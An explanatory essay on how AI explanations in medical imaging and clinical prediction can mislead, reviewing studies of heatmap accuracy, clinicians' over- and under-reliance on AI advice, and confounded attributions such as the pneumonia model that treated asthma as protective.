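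Heatmaps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from the Stanford set, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the reference outline 58% of the time for the better network and 38% for the other. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline 89% of the time.

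The averages combine very different results for different diseases. For the better network, the hottest point was in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts at the American hospital, but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening, a scarring of the lung's lining, in Hanoi. The heart is always in roughly the same place, which makes the 96% less impressive. Qiu drew a box around the hot area of each heatmap and compared it with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere in the image. Under a lenient rule, the misplaced boxes could count as correct for every enlarged heart. For the seven other findings in that dataset, the standard heatmaps reliably beat the misplaced boxes on only two to four. It is possible to pass this test, since radiologists beat the misplaced boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that Qiu could test on the Stanford images.

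Heatmaps did better in some other tests. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system that its developers tested on 4,549 cases annotated by radiologists. Its heatmaps located 89% of lung opacities, 83% of nodules and 64% of collapsed lungs. For nodules, however, only 13% of the heatmap's area overlapped the lesion. The developers reasonably attribute this to the size of the heatmap's blobs, which can't shrink to fit a small lesion. Such a heatmap can still direct a radiologist to the right part of the lung.

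Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether an implausible heatmap indicates a wrong answer. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the corners and edges of the image. At the training hospital, this measure was no better than chance at separating correct findings from false alarms. It worked somewhat better in Hanoi for one of the networks, but the model's confidence was usually a better guide. Their explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that looks like disease to the network, so the heatmap highlights the chest.

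### Different methods, same image

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* compared Grad-CAM and LIME on two networks that classify images of human embryos. Of the area marked by at least one method, only about a quarter was marked by both. For one network, the typical overlap was zero at the morula stage, when the embryo is a compact ball of cells.

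In pathology, the best explanation method depends on the test. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared explanations of networks that look for breast cancer in lymph node tissue, using 2,847 image patches annotated by pathologists. GradCAM++, a refined version of Grad-CAM, overlapped most with the pathologists' annotations, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. SHAP scored 0.46 and ordinary Grad-CAM 0.38. But SHAP came first on a test of faithfulness to the model, which masked the pixels each method scored highest.

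When two methods disagree in this way, the explanation a doctor sees depends partly on which method the manufacturer chose, and the screen normally shows only one. The disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong.

### Bad explanations and bad models

A heatmap can highlight the wrong place because it misrepresents the model, or because it accurately shows that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, warn of models that are "right for the wrong reason" because they take shortcuts, relying on artefacts or the habits of one hospital.

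Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drainage tube, so many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A model can do well on these images by detecting the tube. A heatmap that marks the tube then explains the model faithfully, but the model is dangerous because it will miss patients who have not yet been treated. The tube also meets the statistical association property in the training data, because patients with a tube are more likely to have a collapsed lung.

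Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines can't show whether a mismatch comes from the network or from the explanation method. At the American hospital, the heatmaps for the second of Chapagai and colleagues' networks never had their hottest point inside a radiologist's box around a collapsed lung. The network may have relied on something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the network used, since Grad-CAM worked badly on this type of network in general.

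Researchers can test explanation methods by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) edited photographs to place every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images could sort empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the shortcut. The attribution methods passed the test because their heatmaps emphasised the background. Most people who saw the heatmaps noticed that the highlights were in an unexpected place, but some still recommended the model for sale.

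### Objections to the tests

Clark and colleagues concede that tests on artificial data may be too strict and could lead someone to reject a useful method. For instance, a heatmap that traces only the outline of a shape would show a person exactly where the shape is. But on another of their metrics, which measures how far the heatmap's scores would have to move to match the shape, outlining came last of the four ways of marking the shape that they tried. The test may be too easy in other respects, because the shapes in the moving task stand out far more than most real lesions do.

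XAI-TRIS is designed to count a score for a suppressor as an error, even when the score accurately reflects how the model uses that variable. Anyone who thinks an attribution should describe only the model will object to this standard.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, object to the comparisons with radiologists because a mismatch may come from the model rather than the explanation method. To support this, they ran an experiment on the Stanford images with a network that detects atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They retrained it once to move its heatmaps into the radiologists' outlines and once to move them out.

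| Network | Area under the curve | Hottest point inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 11% |
| Retrained to match the outlines | 0.84 | 58% |
| Retrained to avoid the outlines | 0.83 | 3% |

Grad-CAM was the explanation method for every network, and the networks were about equally accurate, yet the hit rate ranged from 3% to 58%. The hit rate therefore measures the network and the method together, so a low value doesn't show that Grad-CAM is at fault.

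The objection has less force against XAI-TRIS. Only the shapes carry information about the class, so a network that is right nearly every time must be using them, though it may also use the background to remove noise. The objection also matters less in a clinic than in a laboratory, because a doctor receives the network and the heatmap as one product, and a highlight on healthy tissue can mislead the doctor whether the network or the heatmap is at fault.

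### Why there is no error rate for clinics

The tests are good evidence of wrong attribution, the first step in how explanations mislead. Standard methods applied to accurate networks give high scores to pixels that carry no information about the outcome, both in abstract patterns and in brain scans with artificial lesions. The tests don't measure what share of the heatmaps a doctor sees are wrong.

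The tests mostly leave out wrong predictions. Clark and colleagues, Oliveira and colleagues and da Silva all scored explanations only for images the network had classified correctly. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, 47% to 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, and a doctor would see a heatmap for those too.

The numbers also depend heavily on the scoring method. Qiu swapped the two groups of radiologists, so that the outlines previously used as the reference became the ones under test. The X-rays and outlines were the same, but the number of findings on which radiologists outscored a misplaced box fell from seven out of eight to four.

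Researchers also added the suppressors to the artificial tests themselves, so these tests can't show how often suppressors occur in clinical images. A hospital could measure how well its own system's heatmaps match its own radiologists' outlines, but the result would apply only to that system, that hospital and that mix of diseases. Chapagai and colleagues think it would be better for a hospital to use its labelled cases to readjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores. Their better network caught less than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford when it used the thresholds from the training hospital.

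## Unjustified mistrust and misplaced trust

An AI's explanation can lead a doctor to reject a right answer (unjustified mistrust) or accept a wrong one (misplaced trust). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, describes both errors and calls misplaced trust "perhaps even worse". In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) call both errors together the "explainability paradox", because developers add explanations partly to prevent them.

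### Other reasons to reject a right answer

A doctor who overrides a correct answer may still be justified in mistrusting the model. For example, if a heatmap shows that the model relies on drainage tubes to detect collapsed lungs, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis even when the patient's lung has collapsed.

Some people turn against algorithms for reasons unrelated to explanations. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, use the term "algorithmic aversion" for the loss of trust after someone sees a model make a mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists discount AI more mildly, giving its information too little weight compared with their own and not accounting for the overlap between the two (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

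To tell whether an explanation caused people to reject a correct answer, researchers have to show people the same answer with a good explanation, a bad one and none. Few experiments include all three conditions.

### How much an odd highlight should count

The argument for unjustified mistrust is that the highlight falls outside the lesion, the doctor takes this as a sign that the model is wrong, and the doctor then rejects a correct answer.

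The tests with known answers support the first premise. The second is harder to judge, because an odd highlight can be a real warning sign and still leave the answer probably right. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and its highlight looks odd in 30% of the cases it gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the numbers are:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Share right |
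|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight looks odd | 270 | 60 | 82% |
| Highlight looks normal | 630 | 40 | 94% |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Odd highlights are twice as common among the wrong answers, yet an answer with an odd highlight is still right about 82% of the time:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{odd})=\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.6}=\frac{0.27}{0.33}\approx0.82$$

It is reasonable for an odd highlight to lower a doctor's confidence in the AI's answer from 90% to 82%. But a doctor who treats the highlight as proof of a mistake will reject 270 right answers to catch 60 wrong ones.

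Odds make it easier to see how much the highlight adds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{odd})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{odd})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{odd}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{odd}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In the example this is 9 × ½, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of the model. If odd highlights are equally common with right and wrong answers, the last fraction is 1 and the highlight carries no information, so the answer is right 90% of the time whatever the highlight looks like. An odd highlight would make this model's answer more likely wrong than right only if odd highlights were more than nine times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

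Some real heatmaps may be close to this uninformative case, like those that Chapagai and colleagues tested at the American hospital.

Whether a doctor should override the model also depends on how accurate the doctor is. If a doctor overrides all 330 oddly explained answers and is right in 75% of those cases, about 248 patients get the right diagnosis, compared with 270 if the doctor follows the model. A specialist who is right in 90% of them would diagnose 297 correctly and should override it. To choose well, a doctor would need to know all of these rates, which a heatmap doesn't provide.

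### How people react to odd heatmaps

Chu and colleagues tested the second and third premises on 1,058 lay people recruited online, who guessed the ages of strangers from photographs. Some saw the estimate of a fairly good model, and some of these also saw a heatmap. The heatmap either came from the same model, came from a second model deliberately trained to rely on the background of the picture, or was random and highlighted the area around the edges. The age estimate always came from the first model, so these groups differed only in the explanation.

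| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Estimate and a heatmap from the background-reliant model | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The heatmap groups rank in the expected order, but the differences between them are small and not statistically significant. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the model's, and the faulty heatmaps did not significantly lower that either. People rated the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the real ones 5.4. One participant noticed that the model had done a poor job of finding the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

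This doesn't rule out an effect, because the margin of error is wide enough that random heatmaps could have pushed people's guesses about 1.5 years further from the model's. Anyone can also check an age estimate by looking at the face, so these participants had little need of the heatmap. A doctor who is unsure about a scan might pay more attention to a heatmap.

Neurosurgeons in one study noticed odd highlights in an AI's heatmaps but rarely changed their answers because of them. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to look at 25 brain scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and tell the most aggressive grade from the lower ones. For each scan, participants gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after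 seeing a heatmap. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and used the one most faithful to the model.

The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% once they had also seen the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to be statistically significant. The AI was right for 88% of the scans, so the doctors ended up about as accurate as the AI, but not clearly more accurate.

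The heatmaps often looked wrong to the doctors. On average, they rated how closely the highlights matched their own judgement at 6.1 out of 10, and at only 3.1 for one tumour that the AI had graded correctly. One doctor complained about areas outside the tumour that "tend to 'light up'" for no apparent reason. Another couldn't see why the heatmap marked one patch of dead tissue but not a larger one, and found it "just confusing".

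The published counts of changed answers allow a direct check on the third premise:

| Before the heatmap, the doctor | Decisions | Changed after the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| agreed with a right AI answer | 612 | 2 |
| disagreed with a right AI answer | 58 | 6 |
| agreed with a wrong AI answer | 47 | 3 |
| disagreed with a wrong AI answer | 42 | 2 |

In two of 612 decisions, doctors abandoned a correct AI answer after seeing the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues report from this study that 31% of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong, but that is only four of 13 changes. Two of the four could be unjustified mistrust, and in the other two, doctors moved towards a wrong AI answer.

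The study's design may have hidden some mistrust. The doctors had already answered twice before they saw the heatmap, and Jin and colleagues note that people are reluctant to revise an answer they have just given. A doctor who sees the AI's answer and the heatmap together may react more strongly. Many participants also had little interest in the heatmaps, and about two-thirds asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases.

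Doctors' stated trust in AI can fall when heatmaps are bad, although studies rarely report this. Of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured trust explicitly, 24 found that explanations raised it and one found that they lowered it. In that study, ten radiologists lost trust in an AI that finds lesions in prostate scans because its explanations highlighted the wrong places. This is the closest clinical match to the argument's second premise, but doctors who report distrust in a questionnaire may not reject a correct diagnosis.

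### Right answers with bad explanations

People did worse in each of three experiments that paired correct advice with wrong explanations, though it is less clear that mistrust was the reason.

Cabitza and colleagues gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. The answers to 13 puzzles were correct, but six of these came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the student had to find the odd word out. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers", but gave the reason that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

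The students solved significantly fewer puzzles when correct answers came with misleading explanations than with good ones. They were also more likely to keep their first answers, which fits mistrust. But they were about as confident in both cases, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students probably didn't realise the explanations were misleading. If so, they can't have rejected the advice because the explanation looked wrong. They may just have been confused. Each puzzle also seems to have had a fixed explanation, so part of the gap could exist because the puzzles with misleading explanations were harder. The researchers call the study exploratory, which seems right given that it had 22 participants.

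Morrison and colleagues (2023) used a better design, in which participants named the species of a bird in a photograph, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again. Each person saw twelve birds, three for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation. The explanation was a written description of the bird for some participants and three similar photographs for others. It counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. For example, one description of a Cerulean Warbler included a grey head, which the species doesn't have.

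According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. The mistrust argument doesn't easily explain this, because it applies only to people who know enough to see that the explanation is wrong, and a novice may not know what colour a warbler's head is. The result suggests that a bad explanation can do harm by misinforming people as well as by causing mistrust, at least when it is a description or a set of examples. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also notes that such experiments compare correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, so they don't show how bad an explanation has to be before it does harm.

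The most relevant experiment involved clinicians and real AI errors. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed 80 chest X-rays each to 85 doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. An AI suggested one finding per image, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of it was medically correct, regardless of whether it was faithful to the model. Kayser and colleagues then sorted the cases into four types:

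| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated high | Convincing | Misleading |
| Explanation rated low | Confusing | Revealing |

In the "confusing" cases, the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, which could produce unjustified mistrust. Participants performed worse in these cases. In one, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid breathed into the lungs), and participants who saw the poor explanations were less accurate than those who saw none. The "misleading" cases could produce misplaced trust, because a medically correct explanation made participants more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. For example, an explanation may accurately describe a shadow on the lung even though the AI has named the wrong cause.

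This is stronger evidence than the puzzle experiment because the comparison with no explanation separates the effect of a bad explanation from the difficulty of the case. It is not direct evidence about heatmaps, however, because the overall result combines them with written explanations, which had a strong effect of their own and led people to rely on the AI too much. Lower accuracy also does not show what the clinicians were thinking. But when the AI is right and a bad explanation makes clinicians less accurate than they would be without it, some of them have answered incorrectly because of the explanation.

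### Good advice that doctors ignore

Much larger losses come from doctors who ignore correct advice for other reasons. Morrison and colleagues use two measures that reveal these losses. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. Ideally, both would be 100%.

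Jin and colleagues' counts give both figures for the neurosurgeons at the stage when they had seen the AI's answer but not yet the heatmap:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{36}{94}\approx38\%,\qquad \text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{42}{50}=84\%$$

The neurosurgeons usually resisted the AI's wrong advice, but they also often rejected its correct advice. They kept their own wrong answer 58 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer only eight times when the AI was wrong. The heatmap can't have caused the 58 errors, because the neurosurgeons hadn't seen it yet. After they saw it, they corrected six of those errors.

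*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar result for more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Ignoring the AI was more common than relying on it too much, and it reduced accuracy more. Like the neurosurgeons, the participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to persuade.

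A trial with brain scans suggests that annotating the images can make people less likely to ignore correct AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the image. Ignoring correct advice harmed their performance more than following wrong advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations made them ignore correct advice less often and improved their accuracy, especially in the more difficult cases with bleeding.

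The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases and that correct, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With such advice, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. This improvement reflects the advice and the annotations together, so it doesn't show how much the annotations contributed.

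This is evidence against the general claim that highlights cause mistrust. It leaves open whether misplaced annotations cause unjustified mistrust, because the benefit came from accurate ones.

Low agreement with an AI is poor evidence of unjustified mistrust. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022) reports that five clinicians agreed with a chest X-ray model in only 46.4% of cases, although the model was right about 74% of the time in testing. The clinicians could see which abnormalities had led the model to each diagnosis. But they saw only six images each, nobody told them how accurate the model was, and there was no comparison group without explanations. They may have disliked the explanations, distrusted an unfamiliar system or happened to get images that were difficult for the model.

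### Accepting wrong answers

Clinicians do follow wrong advice that comes with an explanation. Martens and colleagues suggest that a doctor could accept flawed treatment advice because the explanation does not conflict with what the doctor already believes, even though the model works differently.

The best-known experiment is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases included predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others included predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that consistently diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which could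 have alerted them when a model was biased.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to 73.0%, the clinicians' accuracy without AI. The biased models' wrong predictions misled the clinicians and did serious harm to their accuracy. The heatmaps failed as a safeguard because they didn't significantly reduce this harm. Accuracy fell slightly less with heatmaps than without them, so the results in the table don't show that explanations create misplaced trust, although people often cite them as evidence of it.

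Ud Din and colleagues mention a similar result from 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, even with numerical scores added. In an eye-tracking experiment, physicians did not look at the explanations any longer when the AI's advice was unsafe. An explanation that physicians ignore can do little to warn them about bad advice or to put them off a correct answer.

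Other studies in the review come closer to showing that explanations add to the problem. In one, explanations made six clinicians more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest display. In a third, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them. The rate was similar for every type of explanation, so it may reflect a general readiness to go along with the AI.

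Expertise offers some protection. A dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared clinicians with lay people and found that those with the least medical knowledge were the most easily misled. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the AI's prediction with no explanation. People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. The doctors in the neurosurgeon study always answered first, which may have protected them from misplaced trust as well as from mistrust.

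DHInsights, which appears to describe the same study, adds that the difference between physicians with and without explanations was not statistically significant. The explanations, which a language model had written, did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, though their accuracy hardly changed.

### When explanations help

Explanations also improve diagnosis in some experiments. Chanda, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on images of moles and melanomas. Adding explanations to the AI's answer raised the dermatologists' accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, eliminating about one error in seven. The explanations named the features that dermatologists look for and marked where each one was. An ordinary heatmap shows only the location, and its lack of medical description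 was one of the neurosurgeons' main complaints.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that doctors who were not radiologists benefited when correct advice came with annotations on the image. The 106 radiologists in the experiment were already accurate in most cases, so advice could hardly improve their results. Each doctor reviewed only eight cases and no real patients were at risk, so the experiment can't show how the same doctors would behave on a ward.

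An average gain can also hide losses. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from images with an AI's help. Explanations made the clinicians more confident but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance, and some did worse with explanations than without. Odd explanations could likewise have led the dermatologists to get a few cases wrong, and they would still have improved by 2.8 points on average if explanations helped them in enough other cases.

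### Which error has better evidence

More and larger clinical experiments have documented misplaced trust than unjustified mistrust. Clinicians follow wrong AI advice, and heatmaps do little to stop them; both findings are about as well established as anything in this field. The evidence that explanations make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice is weaker, and comes mainly from Kayser and colleagues' "misleading" cases and a few small studies of confidence.

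On unjustified mistrust, there is good evidence that doctors ignore correct advice and some evidence that bad explanations make people less accurate when the AI is right. Only Kayser and colleagues tested the second effect on clinicians. None of these experiments shows that a doctor rejected a correct diagnosis because a highlight in the wrong place convinced them the model had made a mistake. The closest thing to a count of such rejections is the two cases out of 612 among the neurosurgeons, but nobody knows why those two doctors changed their minds.

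A low rate of mistrust could still matter, because an accurate model gives far more right answers than wrong ones. If a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a doctor who rejects 5% of the right answers loses 45 of them, while a doctor who accepts 40% of the wrong answers makes 40 mistakes. The neurosurgeons' rate of two in 612 would come to about three in 900.

Researchers have also looked harder for misplaced trust than for unjustified mistrust. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues define the "safety" of an explanation as whether it keeps clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Only six of the 51 studies tested this explicitly, and the review has no corresponding category for correct predictions that clinicians reject because of a bad explanation.

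## False conclusions about what drives an outcome

A doctor who misjudges one answer makes one mistake, but a false belief about a disease can affect every later patient. The sepsis screen described earlier lists a raised sodium level among the factors increasing a patient's risk. A reader could draw four conclusions from this:

1. The model uses sodium.
2. Patients with sepsis tend to have raised sodium.
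3. Raised sodium helps to cause sepsis.
4. Lowering the patient's sodium will help.

Each of the four conclusions is stronger than the one before it, and people seldom notice which one they have reached. For example, "Sodium is driving this patient's risk" could mean any of them.

### A score for a feature the model may not use

Even the conclusion that the model uses the feature can be wrong, because some explanations come from a simpler model that only imitates the real one. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company behind it keeps the formula secret. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores of defendants in Florida and found that race helped to predict the score, even after they allowed for age, sex and criminal record. Critics, including the computer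 scientist Cynthia Rudin, replied that this does not show that COMPAS uses race. The real formula may treat age differently from the reporters' model, and race could help to predict the score only because it is correlated with that difference.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, with 8 points at age 20 and 2 points from age 30 onwards. Half of group A are 20 years old and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who knows nothing about the formula fits a weighted sum of age and group, and gets

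$$\text{score}=11-0.3\times\text{age}+3\times(\text{member of group A})$$

| Person | Real score | Analyst's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 8 | 11 − 6 + 3 = 8 |
| Group A, aged 40 | 2 | 11 − 12 + 3 = 2 |
| Group B, aged 30 | 2 | 11 − 9 + 0 = 2 |

The analyst's formula reproduces every score exactly, but it adds three points for being in group A, which the real formula does not use. The analyst could discover the mistake only by scoring someone new, such as a 30-year-old from group A, who would get 2 points from the real formula and 5 from the analyst's.

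*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) presents a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The tree uses only age, the number of prior crimes and juvenile record, and it uses age only through a cut-off at 26, which a linear function of age can't represent. A model of this type can therefore make predictions without using race, but this doesn't show whether COMPAS uses it. COMPAS could also treat Black defendants unfairly without using race, for instance by using arrest records that reflect unequal policing.

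### A protected attribute in hiring

A feature the model uses may still be a suppressor, like the patient's age in the blood-pressure example. Haufe and colleagues point out that this complicates the search for discrimination by gender or race.

Suppose that women score 5 points higher than men on a recruitment test but perform equally well in the job. An accurate model subtracts 5 points from women's test results. If men average 70 on the test, women average 75, and half the applicants are women, SHAP explains two equally promising applicants like this:

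| | Woman, test result 80 | Man, test result 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 70 | 70 |
| Score for test result | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Score for sex | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Model's output | 75 | 75 |

A recruiter would see "female" listed as a disadvantage, although women in this example are just as good at the job as men and the model treats them fairly. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) suggests that recruiters who already believe women are less productive might take this score as confirmation and hire fewer of them, perhaps for other jobs too. Recruiters without that belief would probably ignore the score, so the two groups would come to differ more. This is a thought experiment, but it is based on the paper's finding, discussed below, that people learn most readily from explanations that match what they already believe.

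The same −2.5 could come from a model that had copied the prejudices of past recruiters. An auditor would need to compare men's and women's test results and job performance, but the explanation contains neither.

### The pneumonia model that counted asthma as protection

The asthma case is harder to dismiss because the model did use the feature, and the feature was associated with the outcome. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

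Another method in the project was less accurate but produced readable rules. The researchers were startled to find a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but, when asked about the pattern, thought it was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. When they arrive with pneumonia, hospitals treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. The early, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

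The model had learned the risk of death under the care that patients actually received, which is not what a hospital needs to know when it decides whom to admit:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})\quad\text{versus}\quad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\,do(\text{treat as outpatient}))$$

Patients with asthma had a low probability of dying with hospital care because doctors had acted as if their probability of dying without it were high. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home and so withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, since hospitals had sent so few of them home.

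The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could fix the asthma problem, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives pregnancy as a possible example. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had made the same mistake about asthma, they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

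Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model. They used 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and 46 features. In its basic form, the model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. They also added ten terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at the curve for asthma and see exactly what the model adds or subtracts, so there is no separate explanation that might misdescribe it. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an area under the curve of 0.857 against 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana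 and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

The asthma score meets two of the three standards set out earlier, because it is faithful to the model and reflects a real statistical association. It fails the third because it does not show how asthma affects a patient with pneumonia. Caruana adds that the same model would be fine for an insurance company, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care and has no plans to change that care.

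The correct score for asthma is not obvious. Setting the asthma term to zero gives patients with asthma an average risk, which *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes as a conservative edit because their true risk may be higher. According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. A likely reason is that related features, such as wheezing, would carry some of the same pattern. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the model had the missing information about care, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient has no record yet of the care that patient will receive. The model would have to predict what happens without intensive treatment, and few patients with asthma in the data went without it.

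People often cite this case as a warning about AI in medicine, and it is a good one, but the researchers could read the rule and so caught the problem. Nobody came to believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and nobody sent a patient home because of the rule. The researchers questioned it because it sounded wrong even to people without medical training, and the doctors could then explain it. The researchers might not have questioned a misleading pattern that sounded plausible.

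### Scores as treatment targets

In intensive care, where researchers have searched AI explanations for treatment targets, a score can make a good treatment look harmful. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. In an invented unit with 1,000 patients, the numbers might be:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 64 of 160 died (40%) | 24 of 40 died (60%) |
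| Less ill | 2 of 40 died (5%) | 76 of 760 died (10%) |
| All patients | 66 of 200 died (33%) | 100 of 800 died (12.5%) |

If severity is the only important difference between patients who get the drug and those who don't, the drug saves lives in both groups. But a model without a measure of severity will learn to associate the drug with death. It predicts a 33% risk of death for a patient on the drug, against an average of 16.6%, so SHAP gives the drug a score of +16.4 points. If the unit stopped using the drug, 100 of the 200 patients would die instead of 66.

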